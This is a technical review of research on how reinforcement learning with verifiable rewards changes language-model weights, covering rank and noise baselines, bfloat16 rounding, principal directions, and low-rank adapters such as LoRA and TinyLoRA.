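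Reinforcement learning produced the most concentrated weight change of the methods that Cai and colleagues compared, but the difference is one of degree. They state that the approximately low-rank form of ΔW in reinforcement learning is "completely absent" in SFT and distillation, yet the leading component also exceeds the noise level in their SFT run and in distillation on fixed answers. Altaf gives a formula for noise: a random matrix with m rows and n columns has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)². For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix this is 1,024, so the leading component of pure noise has about 3.1% of the norm. The leading component has 19.3% in Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, about six times the noise level, compared with 12.6% (about four times) in distillation on fixed answers and 7.7% (about 2.5 times) in SFT. Altaf's own SFT run exceeds noise by a similar factor to Cai and colleagues' SFT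 run, about 2.6.

### Did anyone test reinforcement learning against noise?

Altaf did so only once, with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developers released a copy after every stage of training, including a final stage of reinforcement learning. The change from that final stage is only 0.3% of the norm of the weights, which is so small that rounding interferes. The result is therefore unusable, even though the change looks extremely concentrated, with a stable rank of 1.3% against 33.6% for noise.

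Released models usually store each weight with only eight significant binary digits, so every weight carries a small rounding error, and the difference between two stored models contains the errors of both. Altaf simulated these errors and counted how many singular values of ΔW were larger than rounding alone could produce. For the reinforcement-learning stage, only 3% of the singular values were that large, and 52% of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero. Altaf therefore draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning. The threshold count for this stage was 92% of the maximum, but most of the singular values included in it may have come from rounding.

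The same doubt applies to the nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. Altaf points out that they don't state how small a singular value had to be for them to treat it as zero. Their models used the same eight-digit format, and in the GRPO model an even larger share of weights, about 68%, had not changed. Rounding errors scattered across a matrix raise its rank in the same way as the 0.001 added to the diagonal of the 3×3 example. The 99.4% figure may be correct for the stored numbers but still be poor evidence of how many directions the training used.

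For RLVR, the remaining evidence is the norm shares from Cai and colleagues and the plots from Ye and colleagues. In both, the first singular value stands out. Rounding is unlikely to have caused this, since it mostly adds many tiny singular values. A proper noise comparison would need an RLVR run that keeps its weights in higher precision, as Altaf did for the supervised and preference runs.

### The spectrum of a gradient is a different thing

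ΔW is the sum of hundreds or thousands of training steps, and each step starts from a gradient, which is a matrix with its own singular values. Three of the researchers who compared LoRA with full training, Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), studied these gradients in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and measured how many components it took to capture a fixed fraction of each gradient's energy. After a brief initial phase, that number fell steadily. The gradients' strict rank was almost always full, as it is for ΔW.

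In a control run with SFT, the energy did not concentrate and even spread out slightly. In a second control, which replaced the checker's verdicts with random rewards, most of the concentration disappeared, so learning from the model's own answers can't fully explain it. The trend could partly reflect how many answers contribute to each gradient. GRPO learns nothing from questions on which all answers score the same, so this number changes as the model improves, but with random rewards it stays about the same. The random-reward control therefore does not separate this effect from a change in what the model is learning.

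The authors used the finding to build an optimizer called Ares. At each step it estimates the gradient's entropy effective rank, using squared singular values (which would give 2.29 for the 3×3 example instead of 2.75). It then discards the gradient's weaker components. The estimate covers only the strongest 74 or so components, and Ares never keeps more than 64. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, it beat the standard optimizer, AdamW, at all three model sizes:

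| Model | AdamW | GaLore (rank fixed at 64) | Ares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.2% | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 32.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.8% | 38.8% | 42.1% |

Training thus works without most of each gradient's components, but ΔW need not be low-rank, for two reasons. First, AdamW and Ares both rescale each weight's step by the size of its own recent gradients, which can raise the rank. On the first step, AdamW's rescaling gives every weight a step of nearly the same size and keeps only the sign of its gradient. An n×n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2 for any n > 1, but the matrix of its signs has full rank.

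The other reason is that steps can point in different directions. A hundred rank-1 steps of equal size in perpendicular directions add up to a matrix of rank 100 in which no component stands out. But the total can also be more concentrated than any single gradient. If every gradient contains the same weak signal plus random noise, a hundred steps multiply the signal by 100 but the noise by only about 10. This could explain why the leading component's share of ΔW rises early in training even if the individual gradients don't become more concentrated.

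### How a component with 4% of the energy can carry the gain

The norm of ΔW doesn't depend on which inputs the model receives, so a component with a small share of the norm can still have a large effect. In the earlier example of a matrix with 4,096 singular values, the leading component has 19.3% of the norm and the rest is spread evenly. For an input in a random direction, the other components together change the output about five times as much as the leading one. The balance shifts as the cosine between the input and the leading input direction v₁ increases from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). The two contributions are equal at a cosine of only about 0.08, and at 0.5 the leading component contributes about seven times as much as the other 4,095 together.

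Training also pushes the output along u₁ whenever such an input arrives, whereas the effects of the tail vary from input to input and may partly cancel. A component that looks negligible in the spectrum can therefore dominate the change in output on the inputs that matter for a task. This does not establish that it does so in a given model, and Cai and colleagues' result does not settle the question for the component at its natural size, because they amplified it about fivefold.

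Altaf showed directly that the singular values of a weight update predict little about its effect on behaviour. The test used the smallest Qwen3 model, whose base version solved 59.5% of GSM8K. Altaf built an artificial update with the same singular values as the model's real post-training update, and therefore the same concentration on every measure, but with random directions. The artificial update lowered the score to 5.8%, while the model with the real update scored 64.5% using its own chat format.

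The tail of weaker directions also mattered in that model. When Altaf kept only the strongest directions without rescaling them, retaining 41% of the update's energy, accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 63.4% to 59.3%, partly because more answers broke off unfinished. Removing only the weakest directions, which held 1% of the energy, had no measurable effect. The model's post-training was not purely RLVR, so this does not contradict the rank-1 result, but it is a reason not to assume that a long tail is noise.

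The first of the four claims, that the weight change is numerically low-rank, is therefore false for full RLVR training. For LoRA it is true by construction, although the update can have fewer effective directions than LoRA allows. The measurements support a weaker claim, that the largest singular value is well above what noise would produce, but the remaining singular values together hold most of the energy. Supervised training, and even training on scrambled text, can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone can't explain why one component per matrix would be enough for the gain.

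## Where in the weights does the change fall, and is it the same from run to run?

The leading component of ΔW gives the directions that training changed most. These need not be the principal directions of the base matrix W₀, which are the directions the base model already amplifies most. Suppose a 3×3 base matrix has singular values 100, 10 and 1, and the leading component of ΔW has singular value 3 and the same directions, u₁ and v₁, as the base matrix's weakest component. Adding that leading component raises the base matrix's weakest singular value from 1 to 4 and leaves the other two singular values and their directions unchanged. This change has rank 1, yet it lies entirely outside the two strongest directions of the base matrix.

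Zhang and colleagues describe updates outside the principal directions as consistent with one component dominating ΔW. They are right, but neither finding implies the other. A rank-1 change could strengthen the component with singular value 100, and a full-rank change could act mostly on thousands of weak directions.

### How RLVR and SFT differ

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that RLVR learns mostly outside the principal directions, while SFT works on them. They compared trained models with their starting points in three ways:

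- Principal angles measure how far the space spanned by the strongest singular directions of a matrix has rotated. An angle of 0° means no rotation.
- Spectral drift is the norm of the change in the singular values, divided by the norm of the original singular values.
- Overlap is the share of changed weights that fall in a chosen group. One group, the "principal weights", has the largest entries of W₀ after reduction to its strongest components. Another has the smallest entries of W₀ itself. If changes fell at random, the overlap would equal the group's share of all weights.

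RLVR rotated the principal directions less than SFT did and caused less spectral drift. It changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Models trained with preference methods such as DPO also showed small rotations and little drift, so the pattern is not specific to verifiable rewards.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, took the same measurements on Qwen3-8B and added on-policy distillation, where a stronger model does the scoring:

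| Measurement | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation in a representative layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift, order of magnitude | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Changed weights that are among the smallest 30% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

The SFT column is not a fair comparison with RLVR, because the SFT run started from a different model, had a peak learning rate ten times higher and lasted about five times as many steps. On-policy distillation and RLVR shared a starting model, a set of problems and a learning rate, yet on-policy distillation changed more weights in fewer steps. That difference is better evidence that the training signal matters.

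Shen and colleagues also found that the directions of the weight updates settle early in on-policy distillation. After about 20% of training, they took the 16 strongest input directions of each ΔW and confined all later updates to them. Distillation worked as well as it did without this restriction, but SFT got worse. They report no such test for RLVR, whose directions settled more gradually.

### The proposed explanation

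Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by a limit on divergence, the geometry of the pretrained weights, and rounding.

Clipping and training on the model's own answers both limit divergence by keeping the new model's token probabilities close to the old ones at each step. If K is the largest divergence allowed in a step, and μ measures how quickly divergence grows as the weights move, the norm of the weight change in that step is at most about √(2K/μ).

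Wedin's theorem limits how far such a step can rotate the principal directions. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the largest singular value of the change, divided by the gap between the smallest singular value in the principal group and the next one down. In the example above, the gap between the top two singular values is 90, so a change whose largest singular value is 3 rotates the top directions by at most 1.9°. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLVR favours directions in which changes affect the model's behaviour less.

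Rounding determines which weight changes are visible after training. Models usually run in bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.000122. A weight of 160/8192, or about 0.0195, changes its rounded value only once the accumulated update passes half that gap, 0.000061. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, and the usual optimizers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The weight would therefore need 62 steps in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. A weight one-sixteenth the size would need four steps. At a learning rate ten times higher, as in Shen and colleagues' SFT run, the larger weight would need seven.

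Training software usually keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights. In five models, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that nearly all the precise copies change between synchronisations, compared with under 1% of the bfloat16 weights. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The sparsity that Mukherjee and colleagues found therefore arises largely because the updates are small and bfloat16 is too coarse to register them.

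### Does RLVR avoid the principal directions, or is its change just small?

Wedin's bound explains why the principal directions rotate little. But it can't show that RLVR avoids those directions, because it holds for any small change to the weights, including a random one.

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, tested part of this by comparing spectral drift with what a random change would produce. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries but only 4,096 singular values, so only about 1/4,096 of a small random change's squared norm goes into altering them. As a share of the norm, that is 1/64, or 1.6%. In an RLVR run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the measured share was about the same. On a scale where a random change scores 1, a long RLVR run on a smaller model scored between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, and the SFT stage before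 it scored between 89 and 1,364.

By this measure, RLVR behaves much like a random change of the same size, and SFT is the unusual case. Some of the SFT result could come from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by the same fraction and so changes only the singular values. With Shen and colleagues' SFT settings, ordinary weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 0.3%, the same order of magnitude as the drift they measured.

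The overlap measurements have a different problem, which is that rounding could lower the measured overlap. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were small in W₀, the overlap with RLVR's changes fell even further, as it would if rounding were responsible. They reply that rounding can't be the source of the bias because the optimizer works in higher precision, but they measured the overlap on bfloat16 weights, which are rounded. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same size, or using the higher-precision copies, would distinguish an effect of rounding from a real bias in the updates.

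Zhu and colleagues also rotated attention matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, without changing the model's outputs, and then trained the model. In those two layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those that changed in an ordinary run only as much as chance predicts, while the other layers still matched. They take this as causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. But the experiment does not separate this explanation from rounding, because a rotation also changes which entries are large and which are small, so rounding would move the visible changes as well.

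Better evidence comes from training only some of the weights. The model was a 1.5-billion-weight distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and the scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Non-principal half | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal half | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training the principal half gives a score only about 1.5 points lower than training the other half. *The Path Not Taken* gives no score for the untrained model in this comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain either half recovers.

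*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that full RLVR training spread its update evenly over the base model's singular directions, from strongest to weakest, as one would expect if training neither favored nor avoided the principal directions. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) reports that low-rank adapters that start in the principal directions can also learn well, though less stably. It is safer to conclude that RLVR leaves the principal directions nearly intact because its changes are small, since it is unproven that RLVR actively avoids them.

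These measurements also cover the whole of ΔW. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, the leading component held under 4% of ΔW's energy, so whether it lay well inside or well outside the principal directions would have little effect on the result. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) offers indirect evidence from activations, the vectors that pass between layers. The directions that reproducibly controlled task behaviour were concentrated where activations normally vary little.

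### Old singular values, new directions

If RLVR barely changes the singular values, the trained model might keep its gains with the base model's values, an idea *ISO* calls "spectral inheritance". In a model trained with RLVR for over 3,000 steps, restoring the base singular values while keeping the new directions preserved most of the gains. Combining the new singular values with the base model's directions did not produce comparable gains. Restoring the old values is a mild test, since it undoes only about 3% of the norm of ΔW.

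A harder test holds the singular values fixed and trains only the directions. After 400 steps, this method averaged 47.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B-Base, against 44.8% for the best ordinary AdamW run. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base the scores were 29.4% and 28.2%, and training the singular values as well gave 29.6%. RLVR therefore doesn't need to change the singular values, at least in these settings.

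However, both the input and output directions had to change. In a robot-control model, the researchers cut each matrix to its strongest 90% of components and measured how much of the change a restricted update could reproduce. Keeping the old space of output directions left 45% of the change unexplained, keeping that of input directions left 42%, and keeping both left 87%. Fixing only the singular values left 1.8%, but a small random change would again give a similar figure, so this result may not be specific to RLVR.

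A rank-1 change can fit this pattern. If its input direction comes from one component of the base matrix and its output direction from another, a small change tilts the base directions and leaves the singular values almost the same.

### Which layers and modules change

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that most of the weights RLVR changed were in the layers between the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output head (which turns the final vector into token probabilities). The share of weights changed in these layers varied little with depth. RLVR changed few weights in the embeddings or the output head, and almost never changed the normalisation layers, which rescale vectors. The main difference with SFT was that it also changed much of the output head.

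Within a layer, no single type of matrix stands out. Zhu and colleagues give chance levels of overlap for the seven matrices in one layer of the distilled 1.5B model. Those levels imply that the RLVR runs changed roughly 54% to 64% of the weights in each matrix.

Some layers can matter more than others even when the visible changes are spread evenly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) locates the changes in the middle and late layers of models that handle images and text. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning eliminated the improvements. The improvements therefore required changes to those layers, but this result doesn't show which components of the weight change produced them.

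### Same places, different directions

Zhu and colleagues found that separate RLVR runs change many of the same weights. They compared five models trained from the distilled 1.5B model with different algorithms and data. For each pair, they divided the number of weights both runs changed by the number at least one changed. In one layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed bands along rows or columns that persisted as training went on.

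The overlap is moderately higher than chance. If each run changes 60% of the weights, 36% of the weights would change in both runs by chance, while a ratio of 0.58 means that 44% do. Two of the five models are versions of the same model, ProRL, with the same listed data mixture, which may raise the average.

Rounding could produce an overlap of this size without any shared learning. Suppose half the weights are small and change visibly in 90% of runs, while the other half are large and change visibly in 30%. Two independent runs would each change 60% of the weights. About 45% of the weights would change in both runs and 75% in at least one, for a ratio of 0.60.

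Wu and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They compared the weight changes within pairs of RLVR models layer by layer and found them almost orthogonal, with cosines near zero. Different starting points can't explain this, because the models in each pair shared a base model. The 1.5B pair started from the same distilled model that Zhu and colleagues used, and both models learned mathematics with GRPO. The 7B models also learned the same subject as each other, with closely related algorithms. However, the models were separate releases, and the comparison did not hold their data and training settings fixed.

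The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues record only whether a weight changed, while the cosine also depends on whether it went up or down, and by how much. Wu and colleagues' counts for two pairs of models make it possible to separate place from direction:

| Pair | Training | Weights both runs changed | Expected by chance | Share of those that moved in opposite directions |
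|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | mathematics, mathematics | 11.5% | 3.3% | 49% |
| DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | mathematics, code | 18.5% | 6.7% | 10% |

The 7B pair changed the same weights about 3.5 times as often as chance predicts, but those weights moved in the same direction only about half the time. This is consistent with the two sharing a set of easily changed weights while learning largely unrelated things.

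DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, both of which are in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, don't fit that account. One learned mathematics and the other code, yet 90% of the weights they both changed moved in the same direction. A shared earlier stage of training could explain this agreement, but Wu and colleagues list the same distilled model as the starting point for both runs. Near-orthogonality is therefore not a general rule for RLVR runs from the same base, and it may depend on how closely the training recipes match.

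As in Mukherjee and colleagues' figures, the number of weights counted as changed depends on the cutoff. Wu and colleagues use the same cutoff, 0.00001, while Zhu and colleagues count every change in the stored number. For DeepScaleR, 77% of weights are unchanged by the first rule and 54% by the second. The 0.00001 cutoff misses changes in the smallest weights, where RLVR's visible changes are most common.

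Two runs can share a leading component even if the cosine between their weight changes is near zero. If the leading component were identical in both runs and had 19.3% of the norm, as in Cai and colleagues' DAPO run, and the remaining components were unrelated, the cosine would be 0.193², or about 0.04, which would look almost orthogonal on a plot. Finding out whether separate runs produce the same component requires comparing u₁ and v₁ directly, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues did.

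## Can the same gains be trained through a low-rank update from the start?

The same gains can often be trained through a low-rank update from the start, at least in mathematics. Two groups matched full training with rank-1 updates, and Morris and colleagues recovered most of the gain in one model by training fewer than 200 parameters. Other groups found that rank-1 updates produced no gain, or that updates with ranks above 64 ruined the model. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in how the groups set up training.

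### Rank 1 at its best learning rate

Comparisons between LoRA and full training can mislead because the two need different learning rates. Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA. In LoRA's update BA, B starts at zero, so early changes to A have almost no effect on the model. Thinking Machines found the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. They have no adequate theory for the factor of ten.

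The team therefore tried a range of learning rates for every condition and compared the methods at their best learning rates. Across all experiments, they tested ranks from 1 to 512. For reinforcement learning, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems, with 32 answers per problem. They chose Llama because the Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds.

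Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. The team cautions that noise in reinforcement-learning runs limits the precision of this comparison, so a small gap could have gone unnoticed. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of problems. The learning curves were almost identical for full training and for LoRA at different ranks, and results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME were similar. Under both methods, the models gave longer answers as training progressed and learned to backtrack and check their work.

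In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank runs kept up with full training for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The team attributes this difference from reinforcement learning to rewards carrying much less information than written answers.

The rank-1 result also depends on which matrices LoRA updates. LoRA did worse on the attention matrices alone than on the feed-forward matrices alone, including in reinforcement learning on MATH. In a supervised comparison, this held even when both versions trained about the same number of weights.

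### From LoRA to 13 trained numbers

Rank-1 LoRA still trains two whole vectors per matrix, or 8,192 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Morris and colleagues wanted to go much lower, and they got there in three steps:

```
LoRA        W₀ + BA                              train B and A
LoRA-XS     W₀ + U Σ R Vᵀ                        train R only
TinyLoRA    W₀ + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ        train v₁ … vᵤ only
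```

LoRA-XS applies SVD to the base matrix W₀ and takes the r strongest components. Their output directions (U), input directions (V) and singular values (Σ) stay frozen. Training adjusts only R, an r × r matrix that determines how strongly each input direction feeds each output direction. When r = 1, R is a single number.

TinyLoRA, the paper's own method, replaces R with a weighted sum of fixed random r × r matrices P₁ to Pᵤ. Training sets only the weights v₁ to vᵤ, so a matrix can have one trained number even when r is larger than 1. Finally, TinyLoRA shares these numbers between matrices. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers with seven matrices each, for a total of 196. One number per matrix makes 196 trained numbers, and sharing each number among up to 16 matrices reduces the total to 13.

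Morris and colleagues trained with GRPO on 8,523 hard problems. They tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, averaging over three runs. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023), with the recovered gain in brackets:

| Trained numbers per matrix | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
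|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| About 1/16 (16 or 13 in total) | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | – |
| 1/4 (63 or 49) | 39.9 (47%) | 49.6 (62%) | – |
| 1 (252 or 196) | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
| 2 (504 or 392) | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| 32 (8,064 or 6,272) | 45.2 (82%) | 53.8 (91%) | 52.9 (70%) |
| 512 (129,024 or 100,352) | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
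| Full training | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With 196 trained parameters, the 7B instruction model recovers 87% of the gain, while the 7B mathematics model recovers only 29%. How small the update can be therefore depends heavily on the starting model. Small differences within a column mean little because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and one more correct answer raises the 7B instruction model's recovered gain by almost four percentage points.

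The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another group's paper, so the percentages compare runs from two laboratories. The learning-rate search also covered only the small updates, not full training, which may make the small updates look better by comparison.

### The 76% baseline

The best-known claim about TinyLoRA is that training just 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. But the paper's table lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%. The 76% matches the 3B model's starting score in the same table, so it could be a slip.

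A difference in testing is a likelier explanation. In an experiment with the 3B model, Morris and colleagues describe 70% on GSM8K as an improvement of more than ten points. That means the model started below 60%, but the table lists 76.0%. So both models seem to start lower in the team's own GSM8K tests than in the results it took from the other group, perhaps because the prompt or answer format was different.

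If so, 12 of the 15 points are the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model, and a better prompt might have produced them without training. From the table's baseline of 88.2%, training 13 parameters raises GSM8K accuracy to 91.8%, and full training raises it to 91.7%. Full training gains only about 3.5 points on this benchmark, so the six-benchmark average is better evidence for the method.

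The GSM8K tests also compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With 13 trained parameters, SFT reached 83% and reinforcement learning reached 91%. With 120, they reached 84% and 95%. The two methods differ in the source of the answers as well as the training signal, so either could contribute to the gap.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. They barely improved with fewer than five, and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Among 3B models with 100 trained parameters, Llama scored 60% and Qwen averaged 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case a tiny update might only have to bring out what the model had already learned. This doubt applies less to the rank-1 result from Thinking Machines, which also held for Llama, but a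 rank-1 update of that Llama model trains about 3 million parameters.

### Few trained numbers can still use many directions

"13 parameters" is the number of values trained, while "one component per matrix" describes the rank of each matrix's change, so the first is not an extreme form of the second. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments. If a matrix has one trained number v, its change is v × UΣPVᵀ, which generally has rank 2. Training determines only the size and sign of that change, because the base matrix and the random draw of P fix its directions beforehand.

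A TinyLoRA update with 13 trained numbers therefore has a higher rank in each matrix than a rank-1 LoRA update with 3 million. Those 13 numbers also change all 196 matrices, along 392 output directions in total. In a more extreme case, someone could draw a random full-rank matrix for every weight matrix in a model and train a single number that scales them all. The update would have one trained parameter and full rank in every matrix.

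Training can thus vary at most 13 quantities independently. The result is evidence that a very small family of updates contains a good one, but it does not describe the components of the ΔW that full training produces.

TinyLoRA's update to each base matrix acts only on the matrix's two strongest input directions and produces output only along its two strongest output directions. Zhu and colleagues found that full RLVR barely rotates these principal directions, yet TinyLoRA achieves most of the 7B instruction model's gain by training through them alone.

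### Experiments in which low rank fell short

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* is the most direct challenge to rank-1 training. Its authors trained the 1.5B distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with DAPO and concluded that rank 1 was too restrictive. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* reports an average over six mathematics benchmarks, but those averages don't equal the plain means of the six scores listed beside them:

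| Training | Reported average | Plain mean of the six scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | 44.9 | 38.8 |

The reported average is about six points above the plain mean for the trained models, but only about four points above it for the untrained model. By the plain means, training at rank 1 lowered the score by two points, training at rank 32 left it unchanged, and even full training raised it by only 2.2 points, which is a poor basis for ranking methods.

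Another problem is that the main runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and the LoRA tests of other rates tried only lower ones. If LoRA needs a rate about ten times that of full training, a shared rate puts one of the two methods at a disadvantage. The rank-1 adapter may have been undertrained rather than too small, and testing it at higher rates would show which.

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) also found that a low rank was not enough. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on a single GPU for 24 hours, which in some cases allowed fewer than 300 updates. Rank 8 mostly left accuracy on MATH-500 unchanged, while rank 256 helped some models and made others collapse. Their best model, DeepScaleR, rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024.

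These runs were short, and LoRA starts slowly, so the result may reflect learning speed more than what rank 8 can eventually learn. Khan and colleagues compare ranks but describe no search over learning rates. In their final tests, two of the models have scores that match before and after training to about a tenth of a point in all nine columns, even though both had improved on MATH-500. This is odd, because scores from fresh samples of a changed model would normally differ more.

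Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against plain LoRA, and also a reason not to blame its rank. They compared LoRA with GeoRA, their own variant, both at rank 16. GeoRA starts its adapter from the strongest components of a masked copy of W₀. The mask keeps the smallest weights, together with those that are smallest after W₀ is reduced to its leading components. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, the recovered gains were:

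| Method, all at rank 16 | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 67% | 66% |
| PiSSA | 79% | 88% |
| GeoRA | 104% | 102% |

PiSSA starts its adapter from the strongest components of W₀. All three methods train updates of the same rank, but only GeoRA matches full training. In this experiment, a rank-16 update was enough to produce the whole gain, but training with plain LoRA did not achieve it. More generally, *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* describes LoRA as matching full training "in certain cases".

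The evidence outside mathematics is thinner. Zhang and colleagues also trained on medical questions, where plain LoRA recovered 87% of the average gain, and on programming, where it recovered 67% of a gain of only 2.2 points. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports a wider gap on a set of logic puzzles called Enigmata, where rank-8 LoRA scored 11.8% and full training scored 19.1%. Kazakov and Javat ran each method once and did not try other LoRA ranks on the puzzles, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would have closed the gap.

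### When a higher rank ruins training

On mathematics, the main finding of Kazakov and Javat points the other way. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, in a single pass and with the same learning rate at every LoRA rank. Low ranks worked, and high ranks failed completely:

| LoRA rank | Accuracy | Effective rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 1.0 |
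| 4 | 79.3% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 78.1% | 4.7 |
| 16 | 76.2% | 7.1 |
| 32 | 77.3% | 10.2 |
| 64 | 73.1% | 13.8 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 9.7 |
| 256 | 2.3% | 18.0 |

Full training scored 77.3% with the same random seed, so rank 1 did at least as well. The two-point difference is within the noise, since full training scored 77.7% and 64.5% with two other seeds. The collapse at rank 128 is far too large to be noise.

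Larger batches, meaning more answers per update, made training worse, although they might have been expected to steady it. The rank-64 score fell from 73.1% at a batch size of 64 to 8.7% at 128, and a second seed gave nearly the same result. Larger batches also mean fewer updates in a single pass, which hurt rank 8 too, but rank 8 continued to learn. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised the rank-256 score only to 6.6%.

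A rank-128 update can represent any rank-1 update, including the one that scored 79.3%, so the failure came from the training procedure and not from a lack of capacity. Effective rank does not explain the failure either, because the failed rank-128 update used fewer directions than the successful rank-64 one, while the failed rank-256 update used more.

Thinking Machines trained the same base model on DeepMath without reporting such a collapse. Both teams scaled the LoRA update by 32 divided by its rank. With this scaling, early learning in Thinking Machines' runs was so similar at every rank that the team suspected a bug. Yet Kazakov and Javat's largest-batch runs at ranks of 64 and above stayed near zero throughout. Some other feature of their setup must therefore interact with rank. Kazakov and Javat suggest the batch size, the number of updates and the learning-rate schedule, and acknowledge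 that tuning each rank separately could move the threshold.

*Structure Over Scale* now makes more modest claims than its earlier conference abstract did. The abstract attributed the collapse to degenerate solutions that earn rewards without coherent reasoning, and said that two alternative kinds of adapter consistently beat LoRA and full training. With results from more seeds, the paper now claims only that these adapters are competitive with full training.

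Neither result makes low rank a requirement for learning. Full training has no rank limit at all, and it worked in the same experiment.

### Trainable at low rank does not mean located at low rank

When a rank-1 run matches full training, the two may still have changed the weights very differently, because different changes can have the same effect on the inputs that matter. In the 3×3 example, the leading component adds (6, 6, 3) to the output when the input is (1, 2, 2). Each of the following rank-1 matrices does exactly the same for that input:

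```
6  0  0          0  3  0
6  0  0          0  3  0
3  0  0          0  1.5  0
```

The first matrix responds only to the first entry of the input, and the second only to the second entry. Their input directions are perpendicular, so the cosine between the matrices is zero. If a task's only input were (1, 2, 2), the two matrices would work equally well despite having no overlap in their weights. Their outputs would differ on other inputs, which a benchmark may not contain.

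In real models too, low-rank updates can act on different input directions and still recover most or all of the gain. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each adapter's update acted on the strongest input directions of the base matrix, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, PiSSA scored 0.95 and GeoRA 0.015, so the two updates acted on almost entirely different input directions. Yet PiSSA recovered 79% of the gain and GeoRA recovered all of it. At most one of them can closely resemble the update from full training.

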